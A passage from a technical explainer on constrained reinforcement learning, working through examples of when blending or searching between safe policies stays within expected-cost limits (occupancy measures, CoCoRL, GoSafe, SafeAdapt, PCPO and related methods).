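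Only some sets of numbers are occupancy measures. None of the numbers can be negative, and the robot has to act in a state exactly as often as it arrives there. For episodes of fixed length, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) writes the second condition as

$$\sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}p_{h-1}(s\,|\,s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a').$$

Here $q_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the robot is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $p_{h-1}(s|s',a')$ is the probability that action $a'$ in state $s'$ leads to $s$. These conditions are all linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides like a polygon or a cube.

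In the ward example, two numbers describe the whole occupancy measure: the probability $x$ that the robot enters, and the probability $y$ that it enters and pushes past people. Since $y$ can't exceed $x$ and $x$ can't exceed 1, the possible pairs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The limit $y\le0.1$ cuts off the top of the triangle. A second limit, allowing the robot to enter in at most 60% of runs, would cut off the right side. Each expected-cost limit makes one straight cut, and a convex shape stays convex after any number of straight cuts, though conflicting limits may leave nothing.

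The same feasible set has a different shape when the axes are action probabilities, and a policy between two safe ones can be unsafe. If the robot enters with probability $p$ and, once inside, pushes past people with probability $b$, its expected cost is $pb$. The policies with $p=0.1$, $b=1$ and with $p=1$, $b=0.1$ both have a cost of 0.1, which meets the limit. The policy halfway between them has $p=b=0.55$ and a cost of about 0.30, which exceeds it.

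*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) explains that finding the best policy under expected-cost limits is a linear program in the occupancy measure, because both the objective and the constraints are linear in it. For a small problem with known dynamics, a standard solver finds the exact optimum. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same description with several costs and notes that an optimal policy exists whenever a feasible one does. But the program has an unknown for every state-action pair, which is far too many for most robots. Milosevic and Scherf also warn that a network's parameters determine its occupancy measure in a highly non-convex way, so training a network doesn't inherit the linear program's convexity.

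### Three ways to blend two policies

The robot can choose one of the two policies before its first action and follow it for the whole episode. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, call this a *mixed policy*. If the robot uses the candidate in a share $\alpha$ of its episodes, every expected cost is

$$(1-\alpha)\,J_{C_i}(\pi_{\text{anchor}})+\alpha\,J_{C_i}(\pi_{\text{candidate}}).$$

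This blend follows the straight line between the two occupancy measures, so the slack formula is exact. In the ward example, it gives $\alpha=0.5$ and a cost of 0.1. If both policies are safe, every such blend is safe too, however many limits there are.

However, the robot still runs the unsafe candidate unchanged in half of its episodes. That may be fine for an energy budget, but it does little to protect a patient who is in the ward during one of those episodes. A designer who doesn't know the candidate's cost can assume it is 1, the most any episode in the example can cost. Using the candidate in one episode out of ten therefore meets the limit whatever its actual cost.

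Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration mixes the action probabilities at every step instead. With weight $\alpha$ on the candidate, the robot enters the ward with probability $\alpha$. Once inside, it pushes past people with probability $0.2\alpha+(1-\alpha)=1-0.8\alpha$. The expected cost is therefore

$$\alpha(1-0.8\alpha).$$

The candidate alone has a cost of 0.20. Backing off to $\alpha=0.8$ *raises* the cost to 0.288, and it peaks at 0.3125 when $\alpha=0.625$. Mixing in a small share of the anchor only slightly reduces how often the robot enters, but it adds the anchor's tendency to push past people, which was harmless under the anchor alone because the robot stayed outside.

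The third method averages the parameters of two neural networks, as CPO's line search does to shorten a step. Suppose each network has two parameters, the log-odds of playing A in each state. Both are −4 for the anchor, so it plays A about 2% of the time in either state. The candidate's are 4 and 1.39, so it enters 98% of the time and, once inside, waits 80% of the time. These policies are nearly the same as the original pair. The table gives the expected cost of each blend.

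| Weight on the candidate | One policy per episode | Action probabilities mixed | Parameters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.288 | 0.39 |
| 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.312 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 0.210 | 0.04 | 0.175 | 0.085 |
| 0.134 | 0.03 | 0.120 | 0.05 |
| 0.107 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.04 |

Suppose a line search starts at $\alpha=1$, multiplies $\alpha$ by 0.8 after each failure and measures the true cost at each try. With mixed action probabilities, the first ten tries fail and the eleventh passes at $\alpha=0.107$. By default, FSRL would stop after the tenth try, but OmniSafe would continue to the eleventh. With averaged parameters, the cost rises even higher, but the search passes sooner, on its eighth try, because the log-odds have to change a lot before the robot enters often. The slack formula gives $\alpha=0.5$, which fails for both methods,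 with three times the permitted cost for mixed probabilities and almost four times for averaged parameters.

When the algorithm mixes action probabilities, CPO's surrogate misses this rise and fall because it keeps the state frequencies fixed and so always predicts a straight line. With the anchor as the current policy and exact advantages, it predicts a cost of $\alpha$ in the example. That is too cautious here, since the true cost is never higher. But a real batch from the anchor would contain no runs inside the ward, so the program would have no data to estimate those advantages from.

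Longer episodes can bend the cost curve more. The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities, so $\alpha$ appears in it once per decision. If the robot makes 100 decisions and each follows the candidate with probability 0.99, 37% of episodes follow it throughout. A candidate that crosses a busy corridor safely because it never stops halfway could become dangerous with 1% of the anchor mixed in.

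### One policy with the same expected costs

Choosing a policy per episode isn't the only way to get costs on a straight line. Any occupancy measure $d$ also belongs to a single policy, which *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) recovers by

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')}.$$

In the ward example, the policy recovered from the average of the anchor's and the candidate's occupancy measures enters the ward half the time. The formula weights each policy in each state by how often that policy gets there. The anchor never enters the ward, so its behaviour there has no weight. Once inside, the recovered policy therefore pushes past people with the candidate's probability, 0.2, and its cost is $0.5\times0.2=0.1$.

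This single policy has the same expected costs as the per-episode blend, but only from the starting state used to compute the occupancy measure. If the robot started inside the ward, the average cost would be 0.6 for the per-episode blend and 0.2 for the single policy. From the usual start, the single policy still enters the ward and pushes past people exactly as often as the blend does.

If the robot can use any policy, this construction always provides a safe path between two safe policies, found by increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recovering a policy at each point. In practice, the occupancy measures are unknown, and a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the recovered policies. When a class of policies leaves these out, its safe policies may form disconnected regions. Vignola and colleagues allow for this possibility in their theory.

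A designer can also improve the anchor's behaviour in states it never visits. Suppose the anchor still always turns away at the door but would wait if it were inside. Its occupancy measure is the same as before, so testing it only on its own runs would never reveal the change. Mixing in the candidate at every step now gives a cost of $\alpha\times0.2\alpha=0.2\alpha^2$, which falls as the search reduces $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.5$ the cost is 0.05 instead of 0.30.

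### Policies that differ in only one state

Mixing action probabilities is much safer when the policies differ in only one state. In *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019) prove that mixing two such policies moves the list of expected total rewards from every starting state along a straight line, without any entry reversing direction. The same proof applies to costs, so each expected cost stays between its values for the two original policies. If both policies are safe, so is every mixture, and if the candidate breaks a limit, backing off never makes the violation worse.

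The cost follows a straight line but not at a constant rate. In an example from Dadashi and colleagues, one action ends the episode with a reward of 1 and the other leaves the agent where it is with no reward. If the agent plays the first action with probability $\alpha$, its expected discounted reward is

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.5$, this is already 0.91. The agent faces the same choice again whenever it stays, so a modest probability of ending the episode at each step adds up over time.

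The slack formula can therefore fail even when the policy changes in only one state. Suppose a problem has the same dynamics as this example, and the slack lets the cost move a third of the way to the candidate's cost. The formula would set $\alpha=1/3$, which moves the cost 83% of the way. The correct value is about 0.048. A line search that measures the true cost still works, because the cost moves in only one direction as $\alpha$ increases. The formula is exact if the robot meets the state at most once per episode, as at the hospital's fork.

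The path between two arbitrary safe policies is not guaranteed to be safe. Dadashi and colleagues show cases in which this path is curved and changes direction. They also prove that any policy can be turned into any other by changing one state at a time, in no more steps than there are states. The path is straight within each step, but the intermediate policies may be unsafe.

The order of the changes matters in the ward example. If the anchor first adopts the candidate's behaviour inside the ward, its cost stays at 0 because it still never enters. As it then enters more often, its cost rises steadily to 0.2. If it stops changing when it enters half the time, its cost is exactly 0.1. In the opposite order, the robot starts entering while it still pushes past everyone, so its cost rises to 1 before falling to 0.2. The safe order requires the robot to learn how to behave inside the ward before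 it goes there, which it could do in a simulator or from recordings. A neural network usually changes its behaviour in many states at once, so a designer can't simply choose the order.

### Building a safe set from demonstrations

Convexity lets a designer find safe policies without knowing the costs or their limits. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with demonstrations from people who obey the same safety rules but pursue different goals, such as drivers heading to different places. The method, CoCoRL, assumes each unknown cost is a weighted sum of known features, which for a car might include its speed and its distance from other cars. It calculates each demonstrator's expected total for every feature. Any weighted average of these totals must also meet every limit, because the costs are linear in them.

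CoCoRL therefore accepts a policy if its feature totals lie in the *convex hull* of the demonstrators' totals, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Each flat side of the hull becomes an ordinary limit on an expected cost. A method for constrained reinforcement learning can then train a policy for a new task within these limits. The number of inferred limits may differ from the number of real ones.

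Suppose three drivers have the following totals per trip, and CoCoRL has to judge two new policies.

| | Hard braking | Seconds close behind another car |
|---|---|---|
| First driver | 2 | 10 |
| Second driver | 6 | 2 |
| Third driver | 3 | 3 |
| New policy: accepted | 4 | 5 |
| New policy: rejected | 1 | 1 |

CoCoRL rejects the policy even though it does less of both things than any of the drivers, because the method doesn't assume that lower totals are safer. One of the hidden rules could require a minimum amount of braking. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set whose safety the demonstrations can guarantee without further assumptions.

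If the reward for the new task is a weighted sum of the same features, the best point in the hull is always a corner, which is one of the original demonstrators. The hull is more useful when the reward depends on something the features omit. For example, drivers who turned left or right may show enough about safe driving to train a car to go straight.

The guarantee requires every demonstrator to be safe, since a single unsafe one can extend the hull beyond a limit. It also requires accurate feature totals, and halving the amount by which a policy might exceed a limit takes four times as many recorded runs from each demonstrator. Lindner and colleagues show that the hull eventually contains an optimal policy if the demonstrations are varied and close to optimal, but the true safe set may have very many corners to find. With $n$ limits and $d$ features, the number of corners typically grows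 like $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$, so ten limits and six features could give on the order of 1,000.

In tests on grid worlds and a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned limits that led to safe driving and carried over to new tasks. Methods that infer a reward function from the demonstrations often produced unsafe policies. One reason is that staying within limits can require a policy to choose actions at random, which maximising a reward alone never requires.

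### Limits on every action

If the designer limits the expected cost in each state rather than the total over an episode, mixing action probabilities becomes safe again. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) uses such a limit for problems with a single decision. In each state, the new policy's expected cost may be at most $1+\epsilon$ times that of a reference policy. The permitted action probabilities form a convex set that always includes the reference policy. But an anchor must then meet the limit even in states it never reaches. The anchor in the ward example would fail because of what it would do inside the ward, even though it never enters.

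Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, impose an even stricter requirement: with high probability, every action the robot takes must have a cost of at most $\tau$. They assume a *linear Markov decision process*, in which a known function $\phi(s,a)$ gives $d$ features for each action $a$ in each state $s$. The reward, the cost and the probabilities of the next states are linear in these features, with unknown weights. They also assume that in every state the robot knows one safe action, such as standing still, whose cost is below $\tau$.

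The robot then explores by taking actions between the safe one and others that might earn more. For this to work, the set of available features must contain the whole segment from the safe action to any other point in the set. Such a set is *star-convex* about the safe action, and it need not be convex. A five-pointed star, for example, is star-convex about its centre but not convex, because the segment between two neighbouring tips runs outside it.

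To see how far the robot can go, measure costs relative to the safe action, so that this action costs 0 and $\tau$ is its slack. Suppose another action is in fact safe, but the data so far only show that its cost is at most $\tau+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ reflects the uncertainty. Now move its features towards those of the safe action, keeping a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance. The upper bound on the cost shrinks by the same factor, because both the cost and the uncertainty are proportional to the distance from the safe action. The robot can therefore be sure that the new action is safe as long as

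$$\alpha\le\frac{\tau}{\tau+\Delta}.$$

This is the slack formula with uncertainty in place of the excess. If $\tau=4$ and $\Delta=8$, the robot can go a third of the way. Each action it takes in that direction provides data about the cost there. Once the data have reduced $\Delta$ to 1, it can go 80% of the way.

Without star-convexity, the intermediate actions may not exist. Amani and colleagues describe a robot with one state and two safe actions. Only the first is known to be safe, but the second earns more reward. The features of the two actions point in unrelated directions, so repeating the first reveals nothing about the second, and the robot never tries it. If the limit applies to the expected cost of a random choice of action, the robot can try the second action with a small probability, and the proof no longer needs star-convexity. But the robot then sometimes takes an untested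 action itself, rather than an intermediate one.

A small slack makes learning slower. If the robot doesn't know the cost of its safe action, it first has to repeat the action between $16\log K/\tau^2$ and $64\log K/\tau^2$ times to estimate the slack, where $K$ is the number of episodes. For 10,000 episodes and a slack of 0.5, that is between about 590 and 2,360 repetitions. A fifth of that slack would require 25 times as many. Amani and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems whose feature sets consisted of 100 segments radiating from the safe action. It broke no limits in 10,000 episodes. A method that subtracted a weighted cost from the reward broke some, and raising the weight reduced both the violations and the reward.

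### When the middle of the path is missing

Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints in Non-Convex Feature Spaces*, found a mistake in Amani and colleagues' proof that the robot's total loss of reward grows slowly. The proof assumes that a small change in the estimated value of each action changes the value of the best action only slightly, which is true when the set of actions is fixed. But here the robot chooses from the actions it currently believes to be safe, and a tiny change in an estimated cost can remove the best one from this set.

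Star-convexity fixes the proof because, if a small change rules out an action, a slightly scaled-down version of that action is still available and earns almost as much reward. Roknilamouki and colleagues derive a corrected bound that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log(1/\tau)}$. The total loss still grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

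If the set isn't star-convex, tightening the cost limit slightly can cause a large loss of reward. Suppose the permitted actions are numbers from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, larger numbers earn more reward, and the cost limit sets the largest safe number. When the limit tightens from just above 2/3 to just below it, the best safe action drops to 1/3. In Roknilamouki and colleagues' version of this example, the drop happens at a different cost estimate in each state, so the proof must cover at least as many cases as there are states, and there may be infinitely many states.

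A car joining a main road has a gap of this kind between its two safe options. It can creep forward and let an approaching car pass, or accelerate hard and merge first. A moderate speed would cause a collision, and scaling the fast merge back towards the slow option would produce that speed.

Roknilamouki and colleagues replace star-convexity with the *Local Point Assumption*. First, all the feature combinations within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the safe action must be available. Second, for any action whose cost is within $\iota$ of the limit, the robot must be able to scale it back until its cost is $\iota$ below the limit. There may be gaps between these two regions. The assumption isn't strictly weaker than star-convexity, because a star-convex set need not contain every small change to the safe action.

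Their method begins with $K'$ episodes of *pure exploration*, in which the robot takes random actions at a distance $\epsilon$ from the safe one. The assumption requires $\epsilon<\tau/\sqrt d$, which is small enough to guarantee that all these actions are safe. Since costs are linear in the features, the robot can also learn the costs of actions much further away from small moves in every direction. After this phase, it can jump straight to any action whose estimated cost is below the limit with enough certainty, without trying the dangerous actions in between.

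The exploration phase can be long. The proof requires at least

$$K'\ge\frac{8d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{dH}{\delta}$$

episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $\delta$ sets the permitted chance of failure, plus a second condition that becomes demanding when $\iota$ is small. Halving $\epsilon$ makes the phase at least four times as long.

The experiment used a simulated car with six features, three steps per episode and $\epsilon=0.1$. For these values, the condition above requires more than 19,000 episodes of exploration, but the experiment used at most 2,000. With the longest exploration phase, the car still learned to merge well, and it stayed in its lane throughout training for every length tested. Removing the other car made the problem star-convex, and the method then succeeded without an exploration phase.

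A separate module, trained beforehand, ruled out the speeds that would cause a collision, so the car didn't have to discover the gap by itself. It only had to learn to stay in its lane. The method also needs a fixed set of features in which the costs are linear. A deep network changes its features as it trains, and Roknilamouki and colleagues leave that case to future work.

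## Neural network and learned policy spaces

Expected costs are linear in a policy's occupancy measure, but training adjusts a network's weights, and the set of feasible weights can have a very irregular shape. In the two-state ward example, the cost rose between two policies that behave differently, but in a network it can rise even between two settings of the weights that produce the same policy.

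Suppose a tiny network decides whether the hospital robot stops. Its input $x$ is 1 if someone is in the way and −1 if not, and the log-odds of stopping are

$$f(x)=v_1\tanh(w_1x)+v_2\tanh(w_2x).$$

With $w=(2,-2)$ and $v=(3,-3)$, the robot stops 99.7% of the time when someone is in the way. Swapping the two hidden units gives $w=(-2,2)$ and $v=(-3,3)$, which produces the same behaviour. Halfway between the two, every weight is zero, and the robot stops half the time whether or not anyone is there. Larger networks have far more of these equivalent arrangements, and the policies between them are not guaranteed to be safe.

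Short steps are much less risky. If a cost's curvature along a segment of length $D$ never exceeds $\ell$ in magnitude, the cost can rise above the straight line between its end values by at most $\ell D^2/8$. A segment between two policies that both have a slack of $m$ is therefore safe if $D\le\sqrt{8m/\ell}$. With a slack of 1 and a curvature bound of 16, the segment can be up to about 0.7 long. If the cost were convex, the segment would be safe at any length.

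### A box of safe weights

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) restores convexity by keeping the network's weights inside a convex region. The method is for a policy that is safe on one task and has to learn another while staying safe on the first. The designer supplies a rule that labels every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. The program then puts an interval around each weight and calculates, layer by layer, how far the network's outputs could move as the weights vary within their intervals. It widens the intervals as far as it can while keeping the probability of choosing a safe action high enough in every state.

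If a state has three safe actions, for example, their combined probability must be above 3/4. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/4, and every unsafe action has one below 1/4, so the most probable action is safe. The intervals form a box, which is convex, so every policy on a line segment between two policies in the box is also safe. During training on the new task, the program clips each weight to its interval after every update.

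Anisimov and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds with ten seeds each. In one, an agent had to learn to cross a frozen lake and then a second lake with holes in different places. The agent learned to cross the second lake with every method. When it was tested on the first lake again, only 10% of runs were safe after ordinary training, compared with 60% for a method that penalises changes to important weights and 100% for SafeAdapt.

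The certificate covers only the first task and only a robot that always takes its most probable action. A robot that sampled its actions from the network's probabilities could take an unsafe action almost a quarter of the time in the example above. The method therefore can't certify a mixture like the one at the hospital's fork, or a budget such as 200 watt-hours. It also requires a finite list of states, and the calculated bounds get looser as networks get deeper, which limits the size of the box. Anisimov and colleagues point out that the box may not contain a good policy for either task.

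### Guessing how curved the costs are

A method that relies on a curvature bound needs a way to obtain it. SCPO, which starts a network as a copy of a safe controller, uses a constant $\ell_j$ for each safety condition. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that these constants are difficult to compute exactly for a neural network. Their program first estimates each constant as the steepest slope between any two updates it has measured, where the slope is the difference in the safety value divided by the distance between the weights. If the resulting policy fails its final test, the program multiplies the constants by a fixed factor and computes a more cautious update.

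However, the slope can be much too small as an estimate of the curvature. Suppose the full step has a length of 1, and the safety value at distance $\Delta$ along it is $-1+9.5\Delta-8\Delta^2$, where a positive value is unsafe. The value is −1 at the current policy and 0.5 at the full step, so the slope between them is 1.5. The true curvature is 16. The table shows what happens if these are the only two measurements, the factor is 2 and the line search never shortens the step further.

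| Assumed $\ell$ | Step tried | Measured safety value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 1.50 | unsafe |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.09 | unsafe |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.56 | unsafe |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.04 | unsafe |
| 24 | 0.07 | −0.38 | accepted |

The first step tried is more dangerous than the full step, because the safety value peaks partway along. After measuring the full step, which is unsafe, the program runs four more unsafe policies before it finds a safe one. It then overestimates the curvature and accepts a step of 0.07, although steps of up to 0.117 are safe. It estimates the constants from scratch at the next update, so it can repeat the mistake.

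When the constants are estimated, SCPO's safety proof no longer covers the proposed step, so safety depends on the final test and its list of scenarios. Cao and colleagues do limit the length of each update, and argue that the curvature is more stable in practice because training stays close to the safe controller.

### Safe regions with gaps between them

Even with a perfect curvature bound, a search can only expand into neighbouring policies. The merging car from the previous section is safe only if it waits or accelerates hard, so a search that starts from waiting and tries only safe policies will not find the policy of accelerating hard.

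Vignola and colleagues prove that their method eventually certifies every policy that a continuous safe path connects to the starting policies, and the proof shows where this restriction comes from. If the method missed such a policy, the path to it would have to leave the certified set, so it would contain two arbitrarily close policies, only one of them certified. But costs change only slightly between such close policies, so the method would have certified the other one too, a contradiction. The argument works only if the path is unbroken. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) accepts the same restriction, on the grounds that exploration cannot find a disconnected safe policy if reaching it means running policies that may be unsafe.

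*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) builds on SafeOpt, an earlier method that models the reward and each safety margin as functions of the controller's parameters. A safety margin measures how close a run comes to breaking a constraint at its worst moment, rather than on average. If a controller has a margin of at least 0.5, and the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of parameter change, every controller within a distance of 0.25 is safe. With several constraints, a controller must pass this test for all of them. SafeOpt expands its safe set in this way but can't jump to a separate safe region. GoSafe can, because it runs controllers outside this set and interrupts them before they break a constraint.

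GoSafe records pairs of a controller and a starting state from which that controller is safe. It works through three stages and returns to an earlier one whenever there is something left to learn there:

1. From the usual starting state, it searches for better controllers within the known safe region, as SafeOpt does.
2. It tries safe controllers from other starting states, to learn where each can take over without breaking a constraint.
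3. It tries controllers from anywhere in the parameter space, starting from a state that some known controller can handle.

During the third stage, if the robot's state reaches the border of the region where a safe controller is known, the program switches to a controller that is safe from that state. If a run finishes without a switch, the program has found a new safe controller, possibly in a separate region, and the first two stages then explore around it. An interrupted run might have ended safely, so the program records it and allows a second attempt if the known region later grows past the point of interruption. The second stage has to come first because the program would interrupt almost every run if the known region were small.

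Baumann and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no run breaks a constraint. GoSafe also finds the best controller, to within a chosen precision, if that controller's run never touches the border of the region that the method can safely learn. GoSafe would interrupt every run of a controller that briefly leaves this region before settling, however good the controller was. The proofs also assume known bounds on how fast the margins change, and SCPO requires a guess for the same kind of constant.

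GoSafe tuned a controller for a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. The controller has to keep the pole upright, and GoSafe learned two numbers that set how strongly the motor responds to the angles of the pole and the arm. After 20 runs in the first stage and 100 in the second, it began searching globally. It interrupted most of the runs in the global search but eventually found a second safe region, with a slightly better controller than any in the first region. The pole never fell. A competing method that only discourages unsafe choices found a similar controller after 28 runs in one trial and 18 in another, but had 10 and 7 failures along the way.

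GoSafe therefore needed over a hundred extra runs to avoid a handful of falls, which is worthwhile if a fall damages the robot. Extending this to a neural network policy is harder, because the method has to model the reward and the margins over the whole parameter space. A few hundred runs can cover two parameters but not 9,000. The third stage also requires measuring the state often enough to switch in time. The pendulum's program took 50 measurements per second and switched well before the limits.

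### What convergence means without convexity

For a convex problem, an algorithm that can no longer improve has found the best feasible policy. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show what is provable when neither the reward nor the cost is convex in the weights. At each update, their method replaces both with simple quadratic functions,

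$$\tilde D(\theta)=D^*(\theta_k)+\nabla D^*(\theta_k)^\top(\theta-\theta_k)+\tau\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2,$$

where $D^*(\theta_k)$ is the cost measured in a sampled episode and $\tau$ is a positive constant. It averages these functions over past updates, which reduces the noise, and then moves part of the way towards the solution of the resulting convex problem. Sometimes this problem has no solution even though the original does. In that case the method looks for the weights that exceed the limit by the least.

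With probability 1, the weights converge to a *stationary point* of the original problem. Yu and colleagues analyse one limit but say that both the algorithm and the proof extend directly to several. In the notation used for CPO, a stationary point on one or more limits satisfies

$$g=\sum_i\nu_i b_i,\qquad \nu_i\ge0,$$

where only limits that bind have a positive $\nu_i$. To first order, every small change that would raise the reward also breaks a limit.

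The merging car shows how far this can be from the best policy. Suppose it creeps forward while the other car passes. Creeping faster saves time but raises the risk of a collision, until that risk reaches its limit. At that speed the reward gradient and the cost gradient point the same way, so the policy is at a stationary point. The fast merge may be much better, but no small change to the policy leads to it.

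Convergence also does not guarantee that the intermediate policies are safe. The method may start from an infeasible policy, and because $\tau$ can be any positive number, the quadratic may fall below the true cost. Choosing $\tau$ to be at least $\ell/2$ would prevent this, apart from errors in the estimates, but that again requires knowing the curvature, which is unknown.

### Evidence that the gaps may close

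Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any reward threshold, the policies that meet it form a connected set. A continuous path of policies joins any two of them without the reward falling below the threshold. This holds when a table stores the action probabilities for each state, and also for some very wide neural networks.

For tabular policies, the path from the previous section averages the two policies' occupancy measures and recovers a policy from each average. The reward changes at a constant rate along this path, so moving towards a better policy increases the reward from the start. But the path is usually curved in the space of action probabilities, and a path through a network's weights can be even more complicated.

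A function that Zeng and colleagues use for a related point shows why a connected set may still defeat a line search. It is shaped like a volcano:

$$q(x,y)=-(x^2+y^2)^2+4(x^2+y^2).$$

The points where $q$ is at least 3 form a connected ring around the crater. The points $(\sqrt2,0)$ and $(-\sqrt2,0)$ lie on opposite sides of the ring, both at the maximum height of 4. The straight line between them passes through the centre, where the height is 0. A line search between the two points tests only this line, so it can't find a path around the ring. The centre is also a stationary point, despite being the lowest point in the crater, so a search can get stuck there even though the ring is connected.

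Several limits at once need a stronger result. Each limit could have a connected set of safe policies while the policies that meet all the limits form separate pieces, just as two horseshoes facing each other can overlap only at their tips. Zeng and colleagues do prove something stronger, which they call *equiconnectedness*. For any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, a single path $p$ satisfies

$$J_r(p(\alpha))\ge\min\{J_r(\pi_1),\,J_r(\pi_2)\}$$

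for every reward function $r$ at once. They use it to analyse attacks on the reward and don't discuss limits on costs. But a cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so along this path each cost stays at or below the higher of its two end values. If both policies meet every limit, so does every policy on the path. Under the theorem's assumptions, the feasible set therefore has no gaps, however many limits there are.

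The assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The first hidden layer needs at least twice as many units as there are states. The humanoid network in the first CPO experiments had 64 units in its first layer, enough for 32 states, but the humanoid's states are continuous. Every policy must also keep visiting every state, which rules out an anchor that never enters the ward. Finally, the policy must be able to tell all the states apart. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the result holds when it can't. They note that a similar result for a standard control problem with linear dynamics fails when the controller has incomplete information.

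This also explains why GoSafe could find two separate regions without contradicting the theorem. The theorem applies to limits on averages and to policies flexible enough to represent every intermediate mixture. The pendulum's controller was deterministic, had only two parameters, and had to stay within its limits at every moment.

### Steering a policy by a short code

Another option is to search a space that a network has learned from examples of behaviour. In such a space, each policy has a *code*, a list of numbers much shorter than the network's weights. A second network, the *decoder*, computes the action probabilities from a code and the current state, so changing the code changes the whole policy.

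Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, base their codes on occupancy measures. The ideal code of a policy is

$$h_\pi=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[f(s,a)\big],$$

the average of some features $f$ over the states and actions that the policy visits. This average is linear in the occupancy measure, so halfway between two ideal codes is the code of the policy with the averaged occupancy measure. If each cost were also a weighted sum of the features, every limit would be a flat boundary in the space of codes, and the path between two safe codes would be safe.

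The learned version loses this property. Suppose a bed blocks the middle of a corridor, and one policy steers 30 degrees to the left while another steers 30 degrees to the right. Averaging their occupancy measures gives the occupancy measure of a policy that picks a side at random. But the decoder of Li and colleagues draws each action from a normal distribution, which has a single peak. As the code moves from one policy to the other, the peak moves continuously from left to right, so at some point it is straight ahead, and the robot drives into the bed unless it also brakes. Making the space of codes smoother doesn't help, because any continuous path between the two policies has such a point.

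Li and colleagues train the codes with one objective that makes the decoder reproduce each policy's actions and keeps the space smooth, and another that places policies with similar total rewards close together. Small networks then predict each total from the code. To steer a policy, the program searches for a code whose predicted reward is close to a target while the other predictions stay within their limits, adjusting a multiplier for each limit during the search. This requires no new training or runs.

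Their proofs cover the codes but not the safety of the decoded policies. They prove that a suitable network can approximate the ideal code from $N$ samples with an error of at most $C/N+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. This theorem assumes independent samples and smooth occupancy measures, and it guarantees that good weights exist but not that training will find them. They also prove that the shared space of codes preserves the ordering of policies by reward if the part of the network that separates the different rewards meets a certain condition.

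The main test used a simulated two-legged runner and 100 tasks, each with a random starting code, a target for forward movement and one limit on energy use. The table compares the full method with three simpler ways of training the codes. The first column counts the tasks solved according to the program's own predictions. The other two columns come from running the decoded policies.

| Training | Solved, by prediction | Error in reaching the target | Energy limit exceeded by |
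|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98% | 11.67% | 0.13% |
| No grouping by reward | 11% | 40.8% | 44.13% |
| Grouping without ordering by reward | 55% | 25.47% | 8.93% |
| Ordering by reward, no smoothing | 62% | 12.44% | 3.56% |

The full method's violations were tiny on average, but the average doesn't show how many of the 100 policies broke the limit or how far the worst one exceeded it. The test also used only one limit on one robot, so it doesn't show what happens when several limits conflict.

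The predictors are the method's weak point. In a separate test, a linear predictor of total reward had a mean squared error of 0.029 on the training policies and 0.201 on new ones, about seven times as much. Steering makes such errors more harmful because it searches for codes with good predictions, and some of those predictions are good only because they are wrong. The search also tends to finish right on a limit, as in an example that Li and colleagues plot. If errors in either direction are equally likely, about half of the policies that finish there will break the limit slightly.

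Errors grow quickly away from the training data. When Li and colleagues let the program follow the gradient freely, it reached codes where the predictions no longer matched the actual rewards and the decoder produced incoherent behaviour. They prevent this by finding the nearest training codes at each step and allowing movement only in the main directions in which those codes vary. This keeps the search near the training policies, so it cannot find a safe policy unlike any of them.

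A designer can still enforce limits in such a space with a backtracking line search that starts from the code of a policy whose costs are known to be below the limits. The search would have to run each decoded policy and measure its costs, because the predicted costs come from the same model that produced the step. After a failed test, the search should also move back towards the starting code itself, since a shorter step can decode into a worse policy than a longer one.

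## Methods that reshape the step instead of shortening it

A line search changes only the length of a step, so the tightest limit shrinks the update to every parameter. Other methods change the step's direction or the region it is chosen from. Some need no line search, but they need another way to handle the errors it would have caught.

### Projecting back onto the limits

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split each update into two stages. Their method, PCPO, first takes a TRPO step towards higher reward and ignores the costs. It then moves the result to the nearest point that meets the linearised limit. In the notation used for CPO, the update for one limit is

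$$\Delta=\Delta_R-\max\Big(0,\;\frac{b^\top\Delta_R+c}{b^\top L^{-1}b}\Big)L^{-1}b,$$

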